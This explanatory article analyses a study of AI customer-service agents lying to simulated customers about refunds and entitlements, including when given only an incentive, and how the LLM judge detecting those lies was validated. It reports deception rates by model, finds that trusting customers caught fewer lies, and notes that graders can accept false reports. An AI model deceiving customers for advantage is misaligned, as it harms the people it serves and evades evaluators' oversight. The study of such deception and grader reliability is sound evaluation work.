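The simulated customers could also look up the policy and the record, but the more they trusted the agent, the less inclined they were to do so. Across the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, customers who started with low trust noticed about 72% of the lies that agents told without an instruction to deceive, compared with about 32% for customers who started with high trust. A grader that took a customer's acceptance as evidence of honesty would have passed most of the lies told to trusting customers.

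#### How the researchers chose the judge

Two people labelled 60 test items from the dialogues and settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 items while developing the judge's instructions and kept the other 30 for a final check. They accepted a judge only if it met two conditions on both sets: a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70, and a false-positive rate of at most 15%. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

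κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the humans each call 70% of items lies, they will agree on 58% by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so they need to agree on about 87% to reach a kappa of 0.70. Of the five candidates, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met both conditions.

The paper defines the false-positive rate as the share of the judge's lie labels that the humans rejected. The more common definition is the share of honest items that the judge calls lies, and the two give very different rates here. The published figures fit a test set of 42 lies and 18 honest items, in which GPT-5.1 caught all the lies in every grading run but also called four or five honest items lies. Those errors make up about 9% of its lie labels but 24% of the honest items.

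Such false accusations seem to be rare in ordinary conversations. When the agents had no incentive to deceive, GPT-5.1 found lies in at most 2.1% of conversations for any reported model. False accusations therefore can't explain the highest rates, such as the 52% to 54% of conversations in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied under an incentive alone.

Neither condition directly limits missed lies, the errors a judge makes when it accepts a false claim. Based on the same reconstruction, each set of 30 items contained 21 lies, and a judge could have missed four of them and still qualified. A limit on false positives alone would not have excluded deepseek-chat, a judge that never accused an honest agent but missed about 29% of the lies in the first set. It failed only because its kappa on that set was 0.60.

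GPT-5.1 caught all 42 lies, which is strong evidence that a judge with the relevant policy and record can resist false claims. With only 42 lies, though, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers did not run the judge without the policy and record, so the study can't show how much of its success came from having them. They kept many of the dialogues, so they could grade those again without the policy and record and compare the results.

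#### What the judge still has to assume

The policy and record can't settle every claim. For example, they may contain nothing about a fault that an agent invents in the company's computer system. The human labellers had only the dialogue and the relevant policy facts, so they could have missed the same lie, and the agreement figures would not reveal the mistake.

The researchers' opening question also covers only the customer's entitlement. An agent that knows the customer is owed a refund may still be mistaken about a fee or a deadline. In about a third of the conversations where the agent lied under an incentive alone, it mentioned the option the customer was owed at some point, so its false claim may have been about something else. Leaving out these conversations lowers the deception rate for 15 models from 21.9% to 14.7%. Even the lower figure doesn't count only known lies, because the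 judge recorded whether the agent mentioned the option, not what each false claim was about.

### What Anthropic asks of graders

Anthropic warns in its November 2026 guidance that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty, and documenting the test settings so that others can repeat the evaluation. Business Standard adds that Anthropic itself grades whole conversations and fails a model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

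If a grader fails a conversation for any bad response, a good opening can't offset a harmful answer later on. But false alarms add up, as they do when a judge checks many rules. A grader that wrongly fails 2% of good responses will fail about 18% of faultless ten-response conversations if its errors are independent. If it also accepts a fifth of bad responses, it will pass a fifth of the conversations with exactly one bad response and no false alarms.

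Comparing a grader with experts shows whether they judge the material the same way. If the experts see only what the grader sees, both may believe the same false report, and their agreement will hide the error. To measure how often a grader accepts false claims, an evaluator needs labels based on evidence the grader doesn't have. For example, labellers could check an agent's report against the files it changed, and a specialist could judge whether the instructions in a harmful answer are correct.
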